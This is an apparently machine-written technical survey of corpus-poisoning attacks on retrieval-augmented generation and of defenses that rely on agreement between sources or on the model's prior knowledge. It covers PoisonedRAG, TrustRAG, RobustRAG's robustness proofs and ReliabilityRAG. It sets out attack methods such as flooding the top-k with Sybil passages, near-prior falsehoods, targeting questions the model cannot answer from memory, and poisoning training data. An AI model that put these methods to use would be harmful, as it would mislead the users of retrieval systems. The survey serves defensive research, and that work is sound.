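# Adaptive attacks on retrieval defenses that rely on agreement between sources or on the model's prior knowledge

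## How retrieval defenses use agreement and memory, and what the attacker knows

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads documents found by a search before it answers a question. Without them, the model has only its training data, which stop at some date and cover some fields thinly, and it may fill the gaps with invented answers. Search results help with all three problems, so web-connected chatbots, customer-support assistants and company knowledge tools use RAG.

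The method also means that anyone who can get a document into the searched collection can influence what the model reads and how it answers. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose, such as a false claim about a company's finances or a slanted product recommendation.

Many defenses accept a claim when several retrieved passages agree on it. Others accept it when it fits what the model learned in training, and some combine the two. These rules are reasonable for filtering out honest mistakes, but they are less obviously safe against an attacker who has read the description of the defense and writes documents to satisfy it.

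### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides a RAG system into three parts: a collection of texts (the corpus), a search component (the retriever), and the language model that reads the results and writes the answer (the reader).

An encoder converts every text in the corpus in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. The system converts each user's question the same way. The retriever scores each text by how close its embedding is to the question's, usually using the dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. It keeps the k highest-scoring texts, called the retrieved set or top-k, where k is commonly five or ten. The system then gives the reader the question, the retrieved set and a standing instruction from the operator, and the reader writes the answer.

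Nothing in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. The score measures relevance, and a false passage on the right subject can be as relevant as a true one. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the three collections each held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, but the reader received only five. If m of the k retrieved passages come from the attacker, the poison fraction is m/k, and it can reach 100% even when the attacker wrote only a few of every million texts in the corpus.

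### PoisonedRAG, the baseline attack

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question and a false answer, then plants texts that must rank high enough to enter the top-k and lead the reader to the false answer. Zou and colleagues build each text from two parts, one that gets it retrieved and one that asserts the false answer. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and optimizes the retrieval part against them. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever and uses the target question itself as the retrieval part, since no other text resembles the question more closely.

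The experiments used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three benchmarks, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The first two have corpora drawn from Wikipedia, and the third has a corpus of web documents. GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer for each question, and the attacker planted five texts per question. Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly on the three benchmarks. Under the black-box attack, with Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the targeted questions. This share, called the attack success rate, was at least 88% across eight readers. Zou and colleagues also tried several simple defenses, including perplexity filters, which flag unnatural-sounding text, and found none sufficient.

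Two of their comparisons test the parts of a planted text separately. On Natural Questions, texts that just repeated the question reached the top-k every time but succeeded on only 3% of questions. Texts that just asserted the falsehood succeeded on only 69%, because about half of them failed to reach the top-k. On HotpotQA, texts that just asserted the falsehood succeeded every time, so repeating the question was unnecessary.

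The headline figures need some care because the reader model saw almost nothing but planted texts. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, so the paper's retrieval scores are also the average share of retrieved texts that were planted: 96% on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. Attacks are harder when a single planted passage sits among genuine ones. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this case on undefended systems. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 73% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader and 39% with GPT-4o.

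The 2024 numbers are therefore a starting point, but a poor estimate of today's risk. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reused the original planted texts with a different retriever and newer readers, and measured a 79% attack success rate on Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the original paper. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight readers and found that the best attack depends on the reader, and that attacks weaken at different rates as readers improve. Recent commercial models are still vulnerable. In *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer attack had an average success rate of 62% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5 across seven defenses.

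Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count a success. Most papers count one whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the output. This is fairly accurate for undefended systems. With GPT-4 as the reader model on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 97% by string matching and 92% by human evaluation. String matching is less reliable for defended systems, because a reader that detects a conflict often names the false answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same HotpotQA outputs both ways, with one planted passage per question. By string matching, TrustRAG had no effect, since 60 of 100 answers contained the target whether the defense was on or off. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the count was 11 with the defense on and 35 with it off. On Natural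 Questions, the change of scoring reversed the order of two defenses. A success rate from string matching is probably best read as an upper estimate when the defense makes the reader discuss its evidence.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much a defense hurts the system's ordinary performance. A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. Careful papers therefore report clean accuracy as well, which is the share of questions the defended system answers correctly when nobody is attacking.

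### Agreement between passages

The simplest way to use agreement is a vote. The reader model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system keeps the answer that most passages support. A planted passage therefore controls only one vote, however persuasive its wording. RobustRAG uses a similar approach, and ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest group of passages that do not contradict one another. Both come with proofs of robustness that hold under stated conditions.

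Much of the protection comes from reading the passages separately. Mohanty and colleagues instead had three models from three vendors vote after reading the same pooled passages. When planted text filled the pool, the models agreed at a rate of 0.96 while attack success approached 99%. Models that read the same passages pick up the same errors from them, so their agreement shows little more than that the passages are consistent.

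Clustering defenses treat close similarity between documents as a sign of attack rather than as corroboration. An attacker who generates five texts for one question tends to produce similar ones, so their embeddings bunch together. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that groups document embeddings with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centers, and then drops documents that lie too close to the center of their group.

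A vote favors passages that make the same claim, while a clustering filter penalizes passages that resemble one another. An attacker facing both needs passages that agree on the claim and differ in most other respects. Honest passages about the same event also resemble one another, a pattern that *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) calls benign co-relevance. A filter strict enough to catch every coordinated group will therefore also discard good evidence.

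### The model's own memory

The other signal comes from the model's prior, also called parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. Researchers sample the prior by asking the model the question without retrieval, and its response is called the closed-book answer.

Astute RAG, which Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, designed mainly with ordinary bad search results in mind, merges the prior with the retrieved set in three steps:

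1. The model writes passages of its own about the question. The system sets a maximum, one by default, and allows the model to write none if it has nothing reliable to offer.
2. The system puts these passages next to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external source. The model sorts them into groups that agree, notes where the groups conflict, and discards what is irrelevant. It can repeat this step.
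3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are, and picks one answer. Source, frequency and agreement between memory and retrieval all count in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not directly contain the right answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, memory and retrieval conflicted on 19.2% of questions. In those conflicts, memory was right 47.4% of the time and retrieval 52.6%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them and raised overall accuracy to 61.7%, from 55.5% for plain RAG and 54.5% for the model without retrieval.

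Given this near-even split, memory is hardly a better guide than the search results on average over ordinary questions, so a defense gains from memory only if it can work out which to believe in each case. Memory's reliability also varies widely with the type of question. Claude's closed-book accuracy was 82% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 30% on PopQA, which concentrates on obscure entities. Chance retrieval errors affect both kinds of question, but an attacker can target the kind where the model's memory is weak.

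TrustRAG first clusters the retrieved passages, then draws on the model's memory. In the first stage, it uses K-means to split the passages into two clusters and looks for one that is suspiciously dense. Before discarding a cluster, it measures the word overlap between the passages in it. Planted passages written for the same question share much more wording with each other than with genuine passages, so low overlap is a reason to keep the cluster. This check is meant to avoid losing genuine passages when only one planted passage is present, but it also usually lets that planted passage through to the second stage.

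There, the model writes down what it knows about the question in a single pass with no random variation. It compares this with the remaining passages, groups consistent information, filters out what looks malicious or irrelevant, and decides whether to answer from memory or from the retrieved material.

Zhou and colleagues tested the stages separately and found that the second stage matters most when only one passage is planted. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and one planted passage in five, clustering alone left attack success at 50%, and adding the second stage cut it to 9%. With two planted passages in five, clustering alone cut it to 2%. Attack success against the full defense stayed at 1% or 2% as the number of planted passages rose from two in five to all five. Over the same range, attack success against Astute RAG, which has no clustering stage, rose from 11% to 29%.

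At the highest setting, where planted passages filled the retrieved set, TrustRAG still answered 83% of questions correctly. The model's memory is almost the only possible source of those answers. The benchmark consists largely of questions the model can already answer, which is the most favorable case for a defense that relies on prior knowledge and is very different from the situation in which people need retrieval.

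### The adaptive attacker

The original PoisonedRAG experiments predate TrustRAG, so their planted texts were not designed to evade it. Testing TrustRAG on those texts therefore tests it against a non-adaptive attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is designed after the defense is fully specified, exploits knowledge of that defense, and is limited only by the agreed threat model.

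Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine-learning defenses in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defender must treat the algorithm as public but may keep a small secret, such as fresh random choices at each query, provided that the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. They also argue that claiming robustness means claiming that no attack works, and that a list of failed old attacks is very weak support for this because those attacks were tuned to other defenses.

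In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses for image classifiers and similar systems, whose designers had all tested them against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) circumvented twelve defenses for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

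Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG, a retrieval defense with three layers: a screen for incoming documents, a re-ranking of the retrieved set by trust, and a vote among three models. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, it cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. They then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 test documents passed the screen, the later layers did not compensate, and attack success rose to 62%, compared with 56% with no defense. The attacker only had to read the defense's specification, without optimizing anything or interacting with the retriever.

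Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG against an adaptive attack. They varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted texts, and in another version removed the target question from them. Attack success on Natural Questions with a Mistral model stayed at 11% or below, which is evidence that slightly more varied wording does not defeat the clustering. However, the texts were not tuned against the filter's output, and the conditions favored TrustRAG's second stage because the same Mistral model answers 70% of those questions from memory. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that such tuning weakened its own cluster-based filter, which scored 99% at removing planted documents with varied wording but 72% once the attacker used feedback from the defense to choose which documents to plant.

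"Adaptive" thus covers attackers of quite different strength. Their knowledge can range from a published description of the defense to the retriever's parameters and live feedback from the filter. Their power is always limited to adding text, such as a new web page, a post, a paragraph on an openly editable wiki, or a file in a shared company folder. They can usually add between one and ten passages per question. Zhurekbay and colleagues allow a single document of at most 100 words.

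The attacker cannot change the reader's weights, the retriever, the operator's instructions or the defense, and cannot alter or delete other people's documents. This excludes an insider who edits a genuine document, for example by changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. Mohanty and colleagues discuss that case but place it outside their threat model, partly because such an edit barely changes the document's embedding, so a similarity filter would not detect it.

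### Four assumptions

Within these limits, the attacker can make planted text pass the defender's tests in several ways, each of which targets an assumption that agreement-based or memory-based defenses rely on. The last way stretches the threat model, since most work on corpus poisoning assumes the attacker cannot affect the reader's training. The attacker still only publishes text, but does so where a developer will later collect training data.

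| Assumption | Defenses that need it | Attack that breaks it | Why the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages are a minority of the retrieved set | Voting and consistency graphs | Flooding: planting enough agreeing passages to dominate the top-k, often as Sybil passages, which look like independent sources but have one author | Search concentrates a small campaign. In tests by Li and colleagues, three planted passages formed a majority of the top five in 52.9% of targeted runs |
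| The model knows the answer | Astute RAG; second stage of TrustRAG | Choosing a no-prior question, on which the model has no usable knowledge from training | Memory cannot vouch for true passages either. On fictional questions with no attack, Jung and colleagues saw TrustRAG remove 91% of retrieved documents and accuracy fall from 29% to 6% |
| Falsehoods look unlikely to the model | Astute RAG; second stage of TrustRAG | Planting a near-prior falsehood, a false claim that the model's prior already rates as fairly likely | A slightly wrong date or number gives memory little to contradict |
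| The model's memory is independent of the attacker | Every defense that uses memory as a second witness | Poisoning training data so that the closed-book answer matches the planted claim | Wang and colleagues treat memory as a consensus of the training data, and an attacker who publishes online may have written some of those data |

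## What the robustness proofs guarantee, and when they stop applying

A certificate is a proof that a retrieval defense's answer cannot change if at most k' of the k retrieved passages are malicious. Unlike a test, it can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it holds for everything an attacker could do within that limit.

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG all rely on agreement between passages and come with proofs, but the proofs guarantee quite different things. RobustRAG's guarantee is the strongest, and most of the conditions that limit the other two also apply to it.

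### How RobustRAG reads and combines passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They assume an attacker who knows the defense, the reader model's weights, the question and every other passage, and who can insert k' passages with any content at any rank. Each inserted passage pushes the lowest-ranked original passage out of the top-k, leaving k − k' original passages that the attacker cannot alter.

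RobustRAG then works in four steps:

1. It splits the retrieved set into groups of neighboring passages. By default each group holds one passage.
2. The reader answers the question from each group alone, and replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. The system drops the "I don't know" answers.
4. It combines the remaining answers into one.

The reader answers from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. Larger groups give the reader more text for each answer but leave fewer answers to compare. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, one version of RobustRAG lost seven points of clean accuracy with single passages and none with groups of three. But ten passages form only four groups at that size, so a single planted passage can corrupt a quarter of the answers, and the certificates cover fewer questions.

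For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a simple vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues built two methods for such answers.

Keyword aggregation extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps those whose count is at least min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", α is a fraction and β is a fixed whole number. The αn term lowers the threshold when few passages yield an answer, since a fixed threshold could remove every keyword in that case. The reader then answers the question using only the remaining keywords, listed in alphabetical order.

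Decoding aggregation combines predictions as the model generates its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, RobustRAG computes the probability of every possible next token separately for each group of passages, then adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. If the top token's total exceeds the second-highest total by more than a margin η, the system outputs the top token. Otherwise it outputs the token the model would choose with no retrieved passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

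### The voting certificate

The certificate is easiest to derive for the multiple-choice vote. Suppose that among the k − k' remaining honest passages, the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. The attacker does best by giving all k' planted votes to the runner-up, which brings it to b + k'. A different answer would start from a lower count, and splitting the votes would waste some of them. The winner therefore survives every possible attack if

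a − b > k'

This argument does not depend on what the planted passages contain, so it holds for any text, including text written by an attacker who has read the defense's code.

If k = 10 and k' = 3, seven honest passages remain. Suppose six of them give the right answer and one gives a wrong answer. The right answer then leads by five votes, which is more than three, so the certificate holds. The attacker's best option is to add three votes to the existing wrong answer, which still loses by six votes to four.

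Now suppose that five of the seven honest passages contain nothing relevant. The reader outputs "I don't know" for each, and the system drops them. The other two give the right answer, so its lead among the honest passages is only two votes, which is too small for a certificate. The attack succeeds because three planted votes outnumber two honest ones. The poison fraction is 30% in both cases, but here the attacker wrote 60% of the passages that gave an answer.

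Counting "I don't know" as a vote would block this attack, but "I don't know" would then win with five votes, and the system would refuse a question that two of the retrieved passages answer correctly. The system would also refuse without an attacker whenever most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

The second case is probably closer to ordinary retrieval than the first. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average share of Google results containing the correct answer word for word was 26% for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three passages in ten. Exact matching misses some useful passages, and the share varies widely between questions. But the Google results in Wang and colleagues' tests of Astute RAG were similarly sparse. With no honest errors, the voting certificate covers one planted passage if there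 are two useful honest passages, and two planted passages if there are three.

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) criticize RobustRAG because its certificates need many good passages, each sufficient to answer the question alone, which they argue is rare in practice. Questions that require combining facts from several documents cannot meet the second condition, and Xiang and colleagues leave them to future work. Pathmanathan and colleagues also object to the computation needed to run the reader once per passage. This objection seems weaker, since each run handles only a short text and Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of between 1.2 and 3.7 times.

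### Extending the certificate to free text

For keyword aggregation, the certification procedure sorts the words in the honest answers by count. Words at or above the threshold always stay on the list, because the attacker cannot lower a count. Words that would still fall short of the threshold with k' extra mentions never get on the list. The attacker can control whether each of the remaining words gets on, so the procedure tries every combination of them, runs the reader on each resulting list, and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such words, it skips this search and counts the question as uncertified.

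The default settings limit this guarantee more than is apparent from the formula. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. With ten single-passage groups, 0.2n is never more than 2, so β has no effect, and two planted passages that share a word will always get it onto the list. One planted passage is enough if four or fewer honest passages give an answer, because the threshold is then at most 1. The reader may still answer correctly, since the right answer's words may also be on the list. But once the attacker can add any word, the number of possible lists is unlimited, so they cannot all be checked. Higher thresholds tolerate more planted passages but also discard more honest words.

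The decoding certificate applies similar reasoning to each token. Let A and B be the totals of the two leading tokens over the honest passages. The attacker can add anything from 0 to k' to each total, which gives four cases:

| Lead among honest passages | What the system can write |
|---|---|
| A − B is more than η + k' | Only the leading token |
| A − B is more than the absolute value of η − k', and at most η + k' | The leading token or the no-retrieval token, as the attacker prefers |
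| A − B is above 0 and at most η − k' | Only the no-retrieval token |
| Anything else | Possibly any token, so certification fails |

When the attacker can choose between two known tokens, the procedure follows both branches and collects every answer the system could give. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, which reduces the rule to the voting certificate with probabilities in place of votes. The lead must then exceed k' at every token of the answer.

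The biography experiments used an η of 1 or 4. With η at 4 and one planted passage, certification fails only on an exact tie, because the system falls back on the model's memory whenever the passages do not clearly agree. Retrieval attacks cannot change the token the model predicts without retrieved passages, and many tokens in a long text can be predicted from the sentence so far. But when the system falls back on memory, a token that carries a fact, such as a birth year, comes from the model's prior knowledge. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a person the model knows nothing about. It also assumes that the attacker has not influenced the training data.

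### How many answers RobustRAG certifies

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the procedure proves the answer will be correct, whatever the planted passages contain. Xiang and colleagues measured it on 100 questions per benchmark, with ten Google results and one planted passage per question.

| Task and method | Mistral 7B: clean / certified | Llama 2 7B: clean / certified | GPT-3.5: clean / certified |
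|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 81% / 71% | 78% / 69% | 76% / 70% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer, keywords | 71% / 38% | 64% / 34% | 56% / 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer, decoding | 62% / 37% | 61% / 31% | not reported |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61% / 26% | 56% / 31% | 54% / 37% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 62% / 29% | 53% / 36% | not reported |

The proofs give strong results for multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, which is how people normally use these systems, they cover 26% to 38% of questions when one retrieved passage in ten is planted. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when they make up half of the retrieved passages.

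An uncertified answer can still be correct. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the keyword version on RealtimeQA with PoisonedRAG-style text, Mistral still answered 72% of questions correctly, although correct answers were certified for only 38%. Accuracy under the best possible attack is between those two figures, and neither experiment narrows the range.

The guarantee also weakens if the attacker can rewrite an existing passage, because they can then remove the most useful honest passage instead of the lowest-ranked one. Against such an attacker, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice, and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions with decoding aggregation.

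These certificates can only be computed in experiments, because they require the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. The operator of a live system has neither, but can use a cruder check if the defense relies on a vote. If the leading answer is ahead by more than 2k' votes in the full retrieved set, the attacker cannot have changed the winner, even if all k' planted passages voted for that answer and displaced k' honest votes for the runner-up. With ten passages and k' = 3, this requires a lead of at least seven. This check shows that the honest passages would have produced the same answer, but not that the answer is true.

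### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent group

RobustRAG loses information when it reduces passages to keywords or adds up their token probabilities. Without any attack, GPT-3.5 scored 77 out of 100 on the biography task with ordinary RAG and 59 with keyword aggregation. Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG to choose which documents to trust and pass them whole to the model.

As in RobustRAG, the reader first answers from each document separately. A second model, trained to judge whether two statements contradict each other, then compares every pair of answers. The system draws a graph in which a line joins any two documents whose answers conflict. It then looks for the largest group of documents with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Finding it can take exponential time, but twenty documents have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check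 in milliseconds.

If several groups tie for largest, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In Shen and colleagues' example with five documents, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one consistent group and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another, so the system chooses the first group.

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, the proof is short. Honest documents all agree, so they form one consistent group. The checker finds a conflict between every planted document and every honest one, so a consistent group that contains a planted document can't contain any honest ones. The honest group is therefore the largest whenever planted documents make up less than half of the set.

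The checker Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Their main theorem allows for such errors, but assumes that planted documents make up at most a fifth of the retrieved set and that errors on different pairs of documents are independent. Under these conditions, the chance that a planted document enters the chosen group shrinks exponentially as the set grows.

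The theorem also requires the checker's error rates to be low enough. With eight honest documents and two planted ones, it can still hold if the checker wrongly reports a conflict between honest documents 3% of the time and misses about 22% of conflicts with planted ones. The permitted rate of false conflicts falls as the number of honest documents rises. If the checker's rate stays at 5%, the theorem no longer applies once there are ten honest documents, so it guarantees better protection from larger sets only if the false-conflict rate keeps falling as the sets grow.

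Shen and colleagues therefore simulated the small sets that real systems use, generating 5,000 random graphs for each setting. They assumed a 5% rate of false conflicts, a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones, and no conflicts among planted documents. The probability that any largest group contained a planted document stayed near zero with up to about three planted documents in a set of ten, or seven in a set of twenty. These error rates fall outside the theorem's conditions, so the simulation is separate evidence that the method tolerates a substantial minority of planted documents.

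Two of the simulation's assumptions favor the defender. One is that every document is relevant. In the experiments on real search results, the system first removes documents from which the model answers "I don't know", as RobustRAG does. In the earlier example, this leaves two honest documents and three planted ones, and the planted ones form the largest consistent group.

The other assumption is that the checker's errors are independent. Honest answers to a factual question tend to be nearly identical, so if the checker misses a planted answer in one comparison, it will probably miss it in the rest. Shen and colleagues tried such an attack with a planted answer that offered both the true and the false option. When the planted document ranked first, the system selected it for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the reader usually picked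 the true option. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers only one way of fooling the checker.

Passing whole documents to the reader also allows an attack that RobustRAG's keyword method does not. A document could lead to a harmless answer when the reader sees it alone and a false one when it appears beside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover this attack, but they think it is less practical because the document must eventually support a false claim, which the checker could detect. This reply seems insufficient, because the checker compares only the answers that the reader gave from each document alone.

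For larger sets of documents, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples that favor higher-ranked documents, gets an answer from each sample, and looks for the largest group of consistent answers. In an example from Shen and colleagues, planted documents hold 10% of the total weight and each of 20 samples contains two documents. The probability that at least half of the samples contain a planted document is then at most about 2%.

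The number of planted documents this guarantee can withstand depends heavily on their rank. With two documents per sample, the guarantee stops applying when planted documents hold about 29% of the weight. In the experiments, each document weighed 10% less than the one above it, so four planted documents at the top of a list of fifty would hold about 35% of the weight, while twenty at the bottom would hold less than 4%.

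Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues respond that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, so reaching the top is hard. Their argument is reasonable for a major web search engine but applies poorly to a system that ranks documents by similarity to the question. There, an attacker can get a high rank just by repeating the question in a document, as in PoisonedRAG.

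### PRA-RAG and the bound on movement

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of statement. It retrieves K passages and forms every possible subset of n passages, typically three. It represents each subset by joining the embeddings of its passages, and measures the distance between two subsets as the angle between their vectors. It then looks for the smallest ball that is centered on one subset and contains more than half of all the subsets. It trusts the passages in the central subset and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, then passes the result to the reader model. For commercial models that accept only text, another model first converts the average back into words.

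The method needs most subsets to be free of planted passages. If ε passages are planted, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. This is much stricter than an honest majority of passages, because one planted passage contaminates every subset that includes it. With eight passages and subsets of three, there are 56 subsets. One planted passage leaves 35 of them clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20. Ten passages also tolerate just one. For very large sets, the tolerated share approaches 21% with subsets of three and 13% with subsets of five.

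When the condition holds, Tan and colleagues bound how far an attack can move the center. Let R be a radius such that a ball around the original center still contains most subsets after any permitted attack. The ball that the method finds after the attack also contains most subsets, and its radius is at most R. The two balls must therefore share at least one subset, which is within R of both centers, so the centers are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact center takes a lot of computation, so the practical version approximates it, with a bound of three times the estimated radius.

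This limits how far the embedding moves, but doesn't directly guarantee that the answer is correct. The certified angles are also large. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Across the models and attacks in the main experiments, the average ranged from 48 to 134 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a movement of this size could plausibly turn one answer into another.

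Tan and colleagues can show that the chosen subset is clean only if they also assume that subsets containing a planted passage lie measurably farther away than most clean subsets. They acknowledge that without such a gap, no method based on these distances can guarantee a clean choice. A passage that copies a true account but changes one date may leave almost no gap.

Large sets have too many subsets to check, so the method samples about 200 of them. Tan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the radius calculated from the sample is no larger than the true one. For a safety guarantee, it would be more useful to prove that the sampled radius is not too small, because an underestimate makes the bound too optimistic. Their evidence against a serious underestimate is empirical, with the sampled and full calculations typically differing by less than 3%.

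PRA-RAG performed better in tests than its proof guarantees. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. Tan and colleagues describe this as 20% poisoning, which after rounding down means one planted passage in eight. When they planted four passages in twenty, attack success stayed at 3% or below. The proof does not explain that result, because clean subsets are no longer a majority in that setting.

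### What sets the number of planted passages

All three proofs assume a limit on how many planted passages reach the reader, but none shows that the retriever's results will stay within it. The newer *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a limit without showing that it will hold, in this case that planted passages make up less than half of the retrieved set. It further assumes that the internal representations of planted passages differ from those of genuine ones.

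Xiang and colleagues focus on the case where one retrieved passage in ten is planted, because they trust the search engine and think an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. For attackers who can plant many passages, they suggest adding a separate defense at the retrieval stage. Their assumption is plausible for a popular question on a large search engine, but it did not hold in the PoisonedRAG experiments, where planted texts nearly filled the retrieved set.

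The attacker also doesn't need to control all the top results. Xiang and colleagues observe that a correct answer can be recovered from the passages only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a careful human couldn't tell which to believe. They exclude the model's memory from this argument because a reliable memory would make retrieval unnecessary. The number of planted passages a system can withstand therefore depends on how much honest material exists about each question, and the attacker can choose a question with little of it.

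Retrieving more passages helps only while the additional ones are useful. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose as the number of retrieved passages increased from 2 to 20, but the gains could be smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages carried less new information. If only two honest pages answer a question, a longer list adds passages from which the model can only answer "I don't know", and more slots that planted pages can fill. Three planted pages are then enough to win the vote, whether the system retrieves ten passages or fifty.

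## Experiments in which poisoned passages become the retrieved majority

A vote among retrieved passages fails once planted passages outnumber the useful honest ones. An attacker can usually add only a handful of documents to a collection of thousands or millions, so whether the planted passages reach a majority depends on how highly the search step ranks them.

### How a few documents fill the top-k

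Five planted passages make up about 0.0002% of the 2.7 million passages in the Natural Questions corpus. This share is a poor measure of the risk because the attacker writes the passages for one question, and they compete only with the few documents that closely match it.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures the effect of poisoning on two small collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (medical texts). Five poisoned documents aimed at one question made up 0.10% to 0.14% of each collection. With a search that combines keywords and meaning, a standard measure of ranking quality dropped by about 61% on SciFact, to 0.183, and by about 40% on NFCorpus, to 0.160. The paper's measure of safe retrieval in the top ten fell from 0.663 to zero on SciFact and from 0.622 to 0.006 on NFCorpus. With pure keyword search, copying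 the question into the document caused nearly all of the damage. The tests don't show how a model would have answered from these search results.

For each of 1,000 Natural Questions queries, Li and colleagues generated a plausible wrong answer and three short passages that supported it in different words. They added the passages to the 50 best results of a keyword search, and a semantic retriever then picked the top five for Qwen2.5-7B to use in answering. Over four repetitions, at least one planted passage reached the model in 94.1% of cases. All three reached it in 52.9%, giving the attacker a majority of the five retrieved passages.

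This setup favors the attacker because the planted passages bypassed the keyword search that the honest passages had to pass. When Li and colleagues put the planted passages into the searched corpus instead, exposure fell to 76.6% and the majority rate to 19.9%. Attack success on the exposed questions fell slightly, from 57.6% to 51.3%. That works out to success on roughly 40% of all targeted questions, compared with 55% in the original setup.

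When an attacker plants three passages against this kind of search, a fifth is therefore probably a better estimate than a half for their share of the retrieved set. But planted text made up about 90% or more of the retrieved set in the PoisonedRAG experiments, which used five passages with the question copied into each.

### What a majority does to the vote

Li and colleagues ran RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG on the retrieved sets from their main setup, and the two defenses gave identical answers on every question. This happened because short answers either match or don't, so the largest consistent group of passages is the group that supports the most common answer. The two sets of results therefore count as a single test of voting, and they don't cover RobustRAG's keyword and decoding methods.

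Voting reduced attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2% on questions where at least one planted passage reached the reader, and it lowered clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. Under attack, the system answered 14.9% of questions correctly with the vote and 15.8% without it. The model answered 15.5% correctly without retrieval.

The averages hide a sharp change between one planted passage and two:

| Planted passages in the top five | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG |
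|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | not reported |
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

The two columns come from different experimental designs. For the undefended reader, Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest evidence fixed and changed only the number of planted passages. For the vote, they sorted the ordinary runs by how many planted passages were retrieved. Questions with three planted passages retrieved may also be harder in other ways, which could partly explain the vote's decline.

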